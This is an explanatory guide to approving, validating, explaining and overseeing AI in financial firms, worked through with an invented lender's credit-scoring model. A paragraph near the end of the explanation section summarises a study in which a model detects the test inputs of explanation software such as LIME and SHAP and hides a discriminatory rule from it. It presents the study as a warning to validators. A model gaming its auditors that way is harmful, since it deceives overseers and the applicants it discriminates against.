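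The invented consumer lender can show how such a process runs. Its head of consumer lending wants System A, the credit-scoring model, to refuse every applicant whose estimated chance of default is above 20%, without a loan officer opening the file. About 15% of applicants are above that line, so System A would refuse 30,000 people a year. The lender's process has ten steps:

| Step | Document | Who can stop the process |
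|---|---|---|
| Identification | Triage form | The risk function, by requiring full approval |
| Inventory entry | Entry marked "proposed" | The inventory manager, by withholding "live" status |
| Materiality rating | Scores with reasons | The risk function, by rejecting the owner's scores |
| Proposal | Business case signed by the owner | The owner, by withdrawing it |
| Validation | Report with findings | The head of validation, by withholding clearance |
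| Decision | Signed approval or refusal | The credit risk committee |
| Conditions of use | Schedule of limits and settings | The release manager, if the settings do not match |
| Monitoring | Monthly report | The owner or the chief risk officer, by suspending use |
| Re-approval | Change request and new test results | The committee that gave the first approval |
| Retirement | Closing record | The committee, if no replacement is ready |

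For an email-sorting tool, the lender could fit the first six steps on one page.

### From identification to a proposal

First, somebody has to notice that a system is AI and that it will influence decisions. The FCA takes a wide view of what counts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) lists AI tools that a firm builds, buys or finds embedded in another system, and tools that staff use to support their decisions. System A is easy to identify because the lender's own developers built it.

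A triage form shows which systems need more attention. The Actuaries Institute's *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector*, an Australian guide, includes a template for one and extra fields for a firm's risk register. The lender's form could have just three questions: does the system affect customers, does anyone check its output before the lender acts on it, and does it use personal data? A "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second would send System A to full approval.

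The lender enters System A in its inventory at this point, before anyone has approved it. If the inventory listed only approved systems, a manager could take a rejected proposal to another committee that didn't know about the rejection.

The head of consumer lending then writes the proposal and signs it as owner. Mondaq reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage. A useful proposal explains what problem the system solves, what else the firm could do about it, who might suffer if it goes wrong and how staff would switch it off. It should also quantify the benefit. At five minutes a file, automatic refusal would save the lender 2,500 hours of officers' time a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Applicants would also get a faster answer. These gains are real but modest, and the committee should take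 that into account when it decides how much risk to accept.

### Rating materiality

MAS asks firms to rate materiality on at least three dimensions: impact, complexity and reliance. According to Waystone's summary of MAS's draft, *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), impact covers the effect on customers, operations and compliance. Complexity covers how opaque the model is and what problems its data has. Reliance is how far the firm depends on the AI for critical decisions and customer outcomes.

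A firm still needs a way to combine the three. Suppose the lender scores each dimension from 1 to 5 and gives impact half the weight, reliance 30% and complexity 20%:

Materiality = 0.5 × impact + 0.3 × reliance + 0.2 × complexity

A result of 4 or more is high, 2.5 up to 4 is medium, and anything lower is low. The numbers are illustrative, and another firm could defend different ones.

| Use case | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Result | Rating |
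|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A refuses applicants automatically | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 | High |
| System A picks customers for a mailing | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.1 | Low |
| System B drafts credit memos | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.4 | High |

System A gets a high rating for one use and a low rating for another. The two uses with a result of 4.4 also need different treatment, because System A is simple but nobody checks its refusals. A loan officer reads System B's memos, but System B is a language model whose workings are hard to inspect. The inventory should therefore keep all three scores as well as the total.

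Scores like these are easy to manipulate. The head of consumer lending might argue that impact is only 4, because refused applicants can complain, and that reliance is only 3, because an officer could override a refusal. The result would fall to 3.3, a medium rating, and the proposal would go to a more junior approver. So the risk function should make the final decision on the rating. It should also score impact before accounting for safeguards. Otherwise the owner could lower the rating by promising a safeguard, and the lower rating might mean that nobody checks whether the safeguard works.

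A weighted average can also understate a severe risk. A very simple tool that officers always check, but that could do severe harm, would score 5 for impact and 1 for every other factor, which averages to 3.0, or medium. The lender can correct for this by rating every use with an impact of 5 as high, whatever the average.

### What validators check

In December 2024 MAS published a review of how large banks managed AI models. Most of the banks required independent validation of their more material AI before launch, and accepted a review by the developers' colleagues for the rest. System A has a high rating, so it needs independent validators.

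The 2011 US guidance on model risk divided validation into three parts, and most banks still use some version of this division. The first part is conceptual soundness, or whether the method and data suit the purpose. Validators read the developers' documentation and question their choices. Suppose System A measures income as the average of the last three months. This works for people on a salary, but a self-employed builder who gets little work in winter will look poor in March and comfortable in September. No test on salaried borrowers would reveal the problem, so validators have to examine the design as well as the results.

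In the second part, outcomes analysis, validators compare the model's estimates with what happened to loans that the developers did not use to build it. If the model estimates a 5% chance of default for each of 1,000 borrowers and the estimate is right, the number of defaults will vary by chance around 50. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 7. Any number from 36 to 64 is within two standard deviations and unremarkable, while 120 is about ten standard deviations too high. In a recession many borrowers get into trouble together, so the real range is wider.

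Small groups are much harder to test. Among 100 self-employed borrowers with the same 5% estimate, the lender would expect five defaults, but nine could still be bad luck. With 1,000 such borrowers, 90 defaults would be clear evidence of a problem. In a validation report, "no significant difference" for a small group may only mean that the group was too small to reveal one.

To assess automatic refusal, the validators most need results for applicants above the 20% line, but the lender has made few loans to such people. It could lend to a random sample of applicants just above the line and record what happens. That would cost money and might leave some borrowers with debts they cannot repay, so the sample should be small and exclude anyone who clearly could not afford the loan.

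The third part is continuing performance. Most of this work comes after launch, but the validators should check the monitoring plan beforehand. They need to know that the lender will collect the right data, that somebody will read the reports, and that the live system calculates the same scores as the version they tested.

### What makes a challenge effective

The validators recommend that System A not refuse self-employed applicants automatically, but the head of consumer lending objects. Whether the validators' challenge is effective depends on how the firm handles that objection.

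They must be competent enough to show the committee, in terms it can follow, why the three-month average fails. They need independence, which they would lack if the head of consumer lending set their bonuses or if their targets rewarded quick launches. They need enough standing for the committee to take the objection seriously. Mondaq reports that the FCA wants control functions such as risk and compliance to have the expertise to challenge AI and the authority to intervene.

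Self-employed people make up 12% of applicants, or 24,000 a year. If 15% of them are above the line, the recommendation would return 3,600 files a year to loan officers, adding about 300 hours of work. The committee should side with the validators, because that is little extra work to avoid a known error.

To check later whether challenge works at the lender, an auditor can look for objections that led to changes, such as a narrower population, a lower limit or a delayed launch. The number of refusals is a less reliable guide, because validators who never block a system may be timid, or owners may be fixing the obvious faults before they apply.

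### What a usable approval contains

The credit risk committee approves System A with conditions. A minute that read "System A approved" would be almost useless, because nobody could later tell whether a particular use fell inside it. The lender's approval contains:

- Purpose: automatic refusal of applications for new personal loans where the estimated chance of default is above 20%. It does not cover pricing or marketing.
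- Population: all applicants except the self-employed, whose applications go to a loan officer.
- Limits: at most 150 automatic refusals in a working day. Officers decide any further cases.
- Safeguards: any refused applicant can ask an officer to look again, and officers also re-examine 50 refusals a month, chosen at random.
- Triggers for review: officers disagree with more than five of the 50, the daily limit is reached twice in a month, or anyone proposes a change to the model, its data or the 20% line.
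- Expiry: 12 months after launch, unless the committee renews the approval.
- Suspension: the owner or the chief risk officer can switch System A off at any time without waiting for a meeting.

The committee chose these numbers because System A, without the self-employed, should refuse about 26,400 people a year, or 106 per working day, and ordinary variation would almost never take that to 150. If refusals do reach 150, either the applicants have changed or something has broken, such as a data feed that reports every income as zero. The limit stops wrong refusals on the same day, whereas a monthly report might arrive after 2,000 of them.

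The random sample is there because complaints give a distorted picture. People who complain differ from those who accept a refusal and go elsewhere.

MAS's draft also asked for contingency plans for high-risk uses, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. If the lender suspends System A, its officers will have about 106 more files a day, or nearly nine hours of work. The lender can manage this if it has one or two people to spare who can still assess loans. If it has let them all go to save money, it will have the authority to suspend System A but little practical ability to do so.

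Other systems need different conditions. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the safeguards in an FCA review of how firms use the most advanced AI models in cyber defence included limits on a model's permissions, human approval for riskier actions and controls on access to sensitive data. Such limits would add little to System A, which can only produce a number, but they would matter a great deal if the lender turned System B into an agent.

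### Monitoring, change and retirement

It takes a long time to find out whether a credit model is accurate. If the lender counts a default as three missed payments within a year, it will not have full results for January's loans until the following January, when the approval is about to expire. The monthly report therefore needs faster signals, such as missed first payments, shifts in applicants' incomes and the results of the 50 re-examined files. These can show early that something has changed, though they don't prove that the model is accurate.

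A system's owner should not decide whether their own changes to it need approval. Lowering the cutoff from 20% to 18%, for instance, takes a few seconds and leaves the model untouched, but it could add thousands of refusals a year. The lender's approval specifies in advance which changes must go back to the committee, such as adding a new source of income data, but not minor ones such as correcting a spelling mistake on a screen. When a change does go back, validators can test only what it affects, so re-approval is quicker than the first approval.

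Firms most easily forget the retirement step, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the FCA's account of an AI system's life runs from scoping to decommissioning. Before the lender switches System A off, it has to find out who else uses the scores. The marketing team does, and its mailing list would fail without them. The closing record should give the date, the reason and the replacement. It should also give the location of the old model and its data, because an applicant whom System A refused in its last week may complain a year later. An unplanned retirement is worse, and the National Law Review reports that one firm in the FCA's examples had to redesign its product when the underlying model was retired.

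### Which committee should decide?

The lender sent System A to its credit risk committee. The lender could instead have set up a central AI committee to approve every use of AI in the firm.

In 2022 a forum of UK regulators and industry recommended that firms have a central body for AI governance, but also called existing governance frameworks good starting points, according to the law-firm note *BoE and FCA AI Forum*. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) records that when the regulators later asked firms directly, respondents said their existing governance structures were sufficient for AI. Firms had an interest in that answer because it meant less work, and they mostly gave it before language models had spread through their businesses.

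A central committee can build up expertise and apply the same standards everywhere. It can also notice when five departments want to depend on the same supplier. But its members may know little about lending, and a queue forms quickly if every use of AI has to go through one monthly meeting. It can also become unclear who is accountable. If System A causes losses, the head of consumer lending can say that the AI committee approved it, while the committee can say that it isn't responsible for lending losses.

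The credit risk committee already answers for lending losses, and its members know what a 20% chance of default means, so they are well placed to judge System A. They may lack the background to judge System B, because experience with credit scores does not teach anyone how a language model can write a fluent memo that leaves out a second mortgage.

The most sensible arrangement divides the work between a central group and existing committees. *AI governance for financial services firms*, another law-firm guide, recommends two tiers: a strategic level that sets standards for the whole firm and an execution level that applies them case by case. At the lender, a small central group would keep the inventory, write the rating method and provide specialists to other committees. Existing committees would make the decisions, but one of the specialists would have to review any high-rated generative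 model before they could approve it.

Written delegations then assign an approver to each rating. A department head can approve low-rated uses, the chief risk officer approves medium ones, and the credit risk committee approves high-rated uses in lending. No one may approve a use they proposed. When it is unclear which of two committees should review a use, the central group decides, so that the owner cannot pick the more lenient one.

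### What goes wrong when firms skip steps

The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published on 19 October 2026, are the best recent evidence of how approval fails. They include 20 short case studies and draw on the FCA's supervision of firms, its testing schemes and its conversations with the industry. The FCA does not name the firms or count how many made each mistake, so the examples show that these failures happen but not how common they are.

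Firms that deployed AI tools first and added governance later ended up with gaps in accountability, according to the National Law Review. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called this the wrong way round, Legal 500 reports. For example, if the lender's System A had gone live in January and the committee had first considered it in July, the system would already have refused 15,000 people. The committee could still refuse approval, but it would be under heavy pressure not to, because the lender would have moved its loan officers to other work and a refusal would mean admitting that those 15,000 decisions had no proper basis.

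The firms with no formal process to test, challenge and approve use cases had gaps in their documentation, which made their systems hard to audit. Such a firm may well have tested its system carefully, but if nobody recorded what the testers found or who accepted the remaining risks, it cannot show a supervisor that it did so or learn from the tests when the system fails.

Several of the FCA's other criticisms correspond to a particular step:

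- At the proposal stage, some firms developed tools without a clearly defined need, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).
- In testing, some assumed that customers would understand the AI's output and did not check. Some also accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them.
- In monitoring, some did not adapt their checks as their systems changed.
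- In setting conditions, some relied too much on manual review. Lewis Silkin report the FCA's warning that this can create a false sense of comfort while problems in the model remain.

In one good example, a firm used AI to improve the wording of its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, the firm tested it on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. In another, a firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed use cases before deployment. If the panel can't refuse a proposal, someone else at the firm still has to decide whether to approve it.

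These failures can happen even at firms with good paperwork, which nearly all firms in the UK survey had. A firm can have an excellent policy and still launch a tool without following it, so a supervisor learns more by picking ten live systems and asking to see the approval for each than by reading the policy.

### Is approval too slow?

Some evidence supports the complaint that cautious risk functions delay AI. Many firms told the FCA (2025) that their trial projects often showed technical merit but failed to progress because of concerns such as regulatory uncertainty and skills shortages. An FCA official quoted by QA Financial used the phrases "POC paralysis" (POC means proof of concept, a small trial) and "perpetual pilots".

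Delay harms customers as well as firms. If System A were more accurate than tired loan officers, each month of delay would lead to more mistaken refusals. An approval process that records harm from AI but not from the existing method will be biased towards delay. The proposal for System A should therefore include the officers' error rate.

However, the causes firms gave to the FCA do not suggest that fewer checks would help much. A firm that doesn't know how the rules apply will hesitate with or without a committee, and skipping reviews will not make up for a shortage of skilled reviewers. The Mills Review, an FCA-commissioned study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026, went further and described permissions, monitoring and escalation routes as "the conditions that enable AI to be deployed in regulated environments", according to Freshfields (2026). This is true of controls that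 work, but it does not justify requiring 40 pages of evidence for a tool that sorts email.

The strictness of a review should depend on the materiality of the AI use. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* explains that MAS's draft set controls in proportion to the assessed risk. This approach can save a lot of time. Suppose the lender has 60 use cases, with 4 rated high, 11 medium and 45 low. The share rated high is close to that in the UK survey. If a full review takes 200 hours, a medium one 40 and a light one 4, full reviews for every use would take 12,000 hours, or about seven full-time staff for a year. Reviews matched to the rating would take 1,420 hours, which is less than one person's working year.

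Pilots can also save time. Mondaq reports that the FCA suggests low-risk pilots before full deployment. System A could score applications for three months while officers kept making every decision without seeing the scores. Nobody would lose a loan because of the scores, so a light approval would be enough. The pilot would need a fixed end date, because otherwise the scores could start to influence decisions unnoticed, before anyone had approved the system for live use.

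This process depends on accurate ratings. A four-hour review of a system wrongly rated low will probably miss the problem, and owners have an incentive to prefer a low rating. Each year, internal audit could re-rate five randomly chosen uses from the 45 rated low. If it found one that should have been rated high, the lender would have to recheck the other 40.

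## What explanation does an approver need?

The credit risk committee that approved System A, the lender's credit score, never examined the model itself. Its members read a validation report, heard an argument about self-employed applicants and set some limits. A critic could say that they did not know enough to approve anything:

1. To approve a use of AI is to judge that its risks are acceptable.
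2. That judgement needs reasons to expect acceptable behaviour, including in situations nobody has tested.
3. Only an understanding of how the system works can supply those reasons.
4. The approver does not understand how the system works.
5. So the approver has made no judgement, and the approval is only a signature.

Some regulators have come close to this view. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, quotes a 2001 warning from the committee that sets global banking standards. The committee warned that a "black box" which a bank's staff do not understand well gives no confidence in its ratings. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates goes further, with standards that forbid a firm to consider a supplier's model fit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

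The weak point in the argument is the claim that only understanding can supply the reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, because they could see that it worked. A committee might likewise rely on test results and tight limits. But tests can miss flaws that come from the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. In a model that people could read, researchers found a rule that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records because the hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. No test on the same records would have exposed the rule, since it made the predictions more accurate.

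The argument also assumes that the approver works alone. A committee can rely on its validators, much as it relies on its lawyers, provided that the validators understand the model and the committee can question them. The requirement is then more modest. Somebody with no stake in the launch has to understand the system well enough to predict where it will fail, and the approver has to understand enough for bad news to change the decision. Committee members can check this by naming a finding that would have made them refuse. System A's committee narrowed its approval when it learned how the model measures income, so it passes. If another committee's members cannot name such a finding, their approval can fairly be called "only a signature".

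### Who needs which explanation

People who ask for an explanation of a model may want to know how it works overall, why it decided one case, where it fails, or what would change the result. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless to someone who asked another. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe a model's general behaviour, from local ones, which identify what drove a single output. They expect developers, validators and regulators to care more about the first and customers about the second. The lender's needs divide up roughly as follows:

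| Who | What they have to decide | What they most need to know | Example for System A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | Whether the model is sound | How it works overall and where it fails | How the score changes as income rises |
| Committee | Whether to permit, limit or refuse the use | Where it fails | It misjudges people with seasonal income |
| Board | Whether the risk is within its appetite | Where it fails, and at what cost | How many wrong refusals a faulty data feed could cause |
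| Customer | Whether to dispute, correct or reapply | Why it decided this case and what would change the result | Existing debts were too high |
| Supervisor | Whether the firm is in control | Any of the four, on request | The basis for a refusal from last March |

A list of the model's failures is more useful to the committee than explanations of individual cases. System A refuses tens of thousands of people a year, and the committee could read fifty explanations without noticing that the model treats builders unfairly every winter. The committee can also turn failures directly into conditions of approval, such as excluding self-employed applicants.

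Customers have little use for a global explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that an ordinary borrower may get more from a statement such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". Supervisors may want their own tools so that they do not depend on the firm's account. In August 2025 the BIS Innovation Hub, the HKMA and the FCA started Project Noor to prototype such tools, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025).

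### Models that people can read

The simplest way to explain a model is to choose one that people can read directly. Researchers call such models inherently interpretable. A decision tree is one example. It asks a series of questions, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, and the answers lead to a result that anyone can trace. A generalised additive model is another. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values:

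Score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(history)

A validator can print the three curves and look for anything odd, such as a score that falls as income rises. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule in a similar way.

People may be able to read a model without understanding it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so they would struggle to understand a tree with 400 branches even though they could read it. A simple formula can also hide a problem in its inputs. For example, a curve labelled "income" would not show that System A uses a three-month average.

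Many models are too complex to read at all, because hundreds of features affect one another's influence on the score. For these, analysts use after-the-fact methods, which treat the finished model as a black box and study how its output responds to changes in the input. Three are common:

- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of one applicant, runs them all through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula shows which features mattered most near that applicant.
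- A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, as in the mortgage example.
- SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the output among the features. It was one of the two most widely used methods in the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey.

### A worked example with Shapley values

SHAP is based on a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to models in 2017. The model's features are the team members, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output.

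Suppose a version of System A uses three features (income, existing debt and repayment history) and reports an approval probability instead of a chance of default. The lender refuses anyone below 0.50. The average over all applicants is 0.70, but one salaried applicant gets 0.25 and wants to know what caused their score to be 0.45 below the average.

The calculation starts by pretending to know only some of the applicant's features. The analyst fixes those, fills in the rest from other applicants, and averages the model's outputs. The result for a set of known features S is v(S):

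| Known features | Approval probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Income | 0.60 |
| Debt | 0.50 |
| History | 0.65 |
| Income and debt | 0.35 |
| Income and history | 0.55 |
| Debt and history | 0.42 |
| All three | 0.25 |

The effect of a feature depends on what is already known. Learning about the debt lowers the probability by 0.20 if nothing else is known, but by 0.30 if income and history are known already. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive. For feature i out of n features, it is:

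φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change when i joins S. With three features there are six orders. Any one feature comes first in two of them and last in two, so the changes from joining first and joining last each have a weight of 1/3. It comes second in the other two, once after each of the other features, so those two changes each have a weight of 1/6.

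For debt, the calculation is:

(1/3 × −0.20) + (1/6 × −0.25) + (1/6 × −0.23) + (1/3 × −0.30) = −0.247

| Feature | Change if first | Changes if in the middle | Change if last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.10 | −0.15 after debt, −0.10 after history | −0.17 | −0.132 |
| Debt | −0.20 | −0.25 after income, −0.23 after history | −0.30 | −0.247 |
| History | −0.05 | −0.05 after income, −0.08 after debt | −0.10 | −0.072 |

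The three values add up to the whole drop of −0.45, apart from rounding. Debt accounts for 55% of it, income for 29% and history for 16%.

Shapley values divide up a result that has already happened, so they don't show what the result would be if the applicant's debts were different. The table of known features shows that with other people's debts in place of the applicant's, the average is 0.55, a pass. Adding 0.247 back to 0.25 gives 0.497, which might wrongly suggest that this applicant would fail even with ordinary debts. A customer who wants to know how much debt to pay off needs a counterfactual explanation.

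The method also needs much more computation as the number of features grows. Three features have eight combinations, but thirty have more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts that work only for certain types of model.

### From Shapley values to reasons for refusal

A lender in the United States has to turn these numbers into a letter to the applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the text of the rule on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's website, lets a lender that refuses credit either state its specific reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and the lender can't just cite its internal standards or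 say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. For the applicant above, the letter could list the amount of existing debt, income and repayment history, in that order. The commentary sets no threshold for a "principal" reason, so a cautious lender would include repayment history even though it explains only 16% of the drop.

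The lender's letter does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, the lender can write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be more informative. The lender can therefore comply without explaining what would change the result.

Lenders also have some choice about how to pick the reasons. Under the commentary, they can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The two methods can give different main reasons, and a letter stating either one would be lawful. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 15 for debt. If all applicants average 30 on both, the first method makes income the main reason, because it falls short by 20 points and debt by only 15. If applicants who only just passed average 18 for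 income and 27 for debt, the second method makes debt the main reason, because it falls short by 12 points and income by only 8.

For a scorecard that simply adds up points, the Shapley value of each feature equals the gap between its points and the overall average, so SHAP gives the same answer as the first comparison. When a model's features interact, no feature has a fixed number of points. The commentary also permits other methods whose results are "substantially similar", but a lender would have to work out what that means for such a model. The committee should ask which comparison group the lender uses and require it to use the same one every time. Otherwise, staff could choose the group that produces the least awkward reasons.

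#### Where the US rule stands now

The rule that lenders must give reasons for refusing credit is still in force, but much of the guidance around it is gone. In May 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In 2023 the CFPB issued a second circular, on lenders that use AI and pick reasons from the sample forms. There it described refusal notices as a way to detect discrimination and help customers correct lenders' mistakes.

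The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it gave only general reasons, chiefly a new policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on firms. It said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The agency also said it was reducing its own enforcement to what statute requires.

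In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. The amendments removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be discriminatory because of its results. They left the section on refusal notices unchanged, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the changes. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 while a legal challenge continued, according to National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor*.

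A lender whose model is too complex to yield accurate reasons therefore still breaks the rule, with or without the 2022 circular, although the CFPB is less likely to pursue the violation. Applicants can still sue over inaccurate reasons without proving that the lender meant to discriminate, because the amended regulation requires proof of intent only for discrimination claims.

Some states are adding requirements. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* describes rules that Colorado adopted on 19 November 2026. After an adverse automated decision, consumers can ask to see and correct the personal data behind it. Lenders' federal notices can meet the state's disclosure duty if they also satisfy state law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement.

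### Can an approver trust these explanations?

Accurate reasons require a faithful explanation, one that describes what produced the output. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that methods for explaining a model's output after the fact cannot guarantee this. A simplified explanation that matched the model in every case would make the original model unnecessary. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the applicant cannot tell which group they are in. Rudin concluded that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start.

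Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom had run into conflicting explanations in their everyday work. They also compared six methods on several datasets, including one on credit, and found that the methods frequently disagreed about which features mattered most. People tended to settle these disagreements by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. The interview sample was small, and some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. But a refusal letter has room for only a few reasons, and the choice of method can determine which ones the applicant reads.

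Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) ran 12 methods on 40 datasets and found high disagreement between them. Someone choosing among several valid explanations could often include or exclude a particular feature. A lender that doesn't want to mention an applicant's postcode may be able to find a truthful explanation that leaves it out.

A dishonest developer can also design a model to mislead explanation software. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered or invented applicants, many of whom look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues (2020) built a model that detected such cases and applied a harmless rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real people. On German records of 1,000 borrowers, the discriminatory rule used only gender, yet LIME's explanations pointed to the size of the loan payments relative to income. Such deliberate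 deception is unlikely from the lender's own developers, so the study is a better reason for caution about explanations that come ready-made from a supplier, or from any team that wants its system approved. Validators should run the explanation software themselves and choose their own test cases.

An explanation can give people too much confidence even if it isn't meant to mislead. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists who used SHAP and an interpretable additive model, through observation and a survey of 197 respondents. Many trusted the tools more than they should have, and few could correctly describe what the charts showed. A credit committee that sees a SHAP chart on a slide for thirty seconds will probably not read it any better.

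Even an interpretable model does not ensure that an approver will catch its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see inside a simple model were better at predicting what it would do but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were not professional reviewers and had no money of their own at stake, so the size of the effect in a bank is uncertain.

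In 2022, FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to test explanation tools from seven companies on credit models. Some of the tools reliably found features that drove a refusal, though none was best at everything. Lenders should therefore test the explanations in their refusal letters as well as the model. For example, the lender could take 200 refused applicants, replace all the features named in each letter with typical values at the same time, and run System A again. If the scores barely move, the letters are wrong. Changing the features one at a time would miss their interactions.

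### Giving up explainability for performance

If the most accurate models are also the hardest to explain, strict demands for explanation could keep firms from using them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want regulators to recognise this trade-off openly. They point out that current guidance on model risk applies the strictest requirements to the riskiest models, and that opacity makes a model riskier, so explanation matters most for the models that are hardest to explain. They also cite Dutch regulators, who observed that AI sometimes gives results that look unintuitive but estimate credit exposure better than traditional models do. An approver who rejects every unintuitive result would lose that extra accuracy.

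A modest response, which they take from the European Banking Authority, is to make developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in various scenarios. Their bolder proposal is for regulators to grant a waiver to a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The shortfall would have to be limited, and the firm would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight and automatic circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions. For models that set a bank's minimum capital, regulators could restrict the waiver to certain types of exposure or impose a stricter floor on the result.

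The waiver makes sense for fraud detection, where missed thefts do real harm and few customers need a detailed account of why the bank paused a payment. It is harder to accept for loan refusals, because the safeguards protect the bank more than the applicant. A circuit breaker, for example, does not help an applicant who is given the wrong reasons while the system is otherwise running normally. In the United States, a supervisor's waiver also could not remove the duty to give accurate reasons, which comes from a separate law.

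The trade-off may also be smaller than it looks. Rudin argued that on well-organised data with meaningful features, which most lenders hold, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have similar doubts.

The lender can test whether a complex model prevents more defaults, but it will need a lot of data. Suppose 5.0% of borrowers default under an interpretable version of System A and 4.8% under a complex one. On 170,000 loans a year, the complex version would prevent 340 defaults, a worthwhile reduction. But in two separate test samples of 20,000 loans each, the lender would expect 1,000 defaults against 960. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 40, because the standard deviation of the difference is about 43. With 170,000 loans in each sample, the expected gap would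 be 340 and the standard deviation about 126, which is fairly convincing. Until the lender has evidence on that scale, the committee should choose the interpretable version.

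## What must a board know, and how does it find out?

The committee that approved System A, the lender's credit-scoring model, could question the people who had tested it. The board meets four times a year and learns about AI almost entirely from papers that other people write, so its awareness depends as much on the reporting as on the directors.

A director may know only that the lender uses AI to refuse loans. A better-informed director also knows that System A could misjudge people with irregular pay, and roughly how many people that would affect. To challenge management when the head of consumer lending says all is well, a director also needs to know to ask how many refusals officers re-examined, who picked those cases, and which group of applicants fared worst.

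Some boards lack even basic knowledge of their firm's AI. In a May 2026 survey of US bank directors and chief executives, 21% said their board did not oversee AI risks (McCormick, 2026, *2026 Governance Best Practices Survey*). A partner at the law firm that sponsored the survey wondered whether such directors knew their bank was using AI at all. Management may not know all the ways the firm uses AI either. When ASIC (2024), Australia's financial conduct regulator, asked 23 firms about their AI, some needed extra time to list their uses, and one discovered models missing from its register. ASIC's information dates from December 2023, so some of these firms probably keep better records now.

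### Which decisions belong to the board?

The board should keep the decisions that set limits for everyone else. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, published draft guidance on AI in June 2026. In the draft, the board and senior management set boundaries for AI through the firm's risk appetite. These boundaries may include bans on some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. The board and senior management also provide staff and money and revisit past decisions, including decisions not to use AI. The final version of October 2026 still gives them the key role in setting the overall approach, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). But the FSB mostly treats the two together, so each firm has to divide the work between them.

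At the lender, the board could decide whether any system may refuse a customer without a person reviewing the case, how many wrong refusals are tolerable, and how far the firm may depend on one supplier. It could leave the 20% cut-off to the credit risk committee and the choice of tests to the validators. The board should also decide whether System B, the language model that drafts credit memos, may ever become an agent. If it may, someone must decide when it has to stop and ask a person. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB's final guidance calls for clear, risk-based triggers for this.

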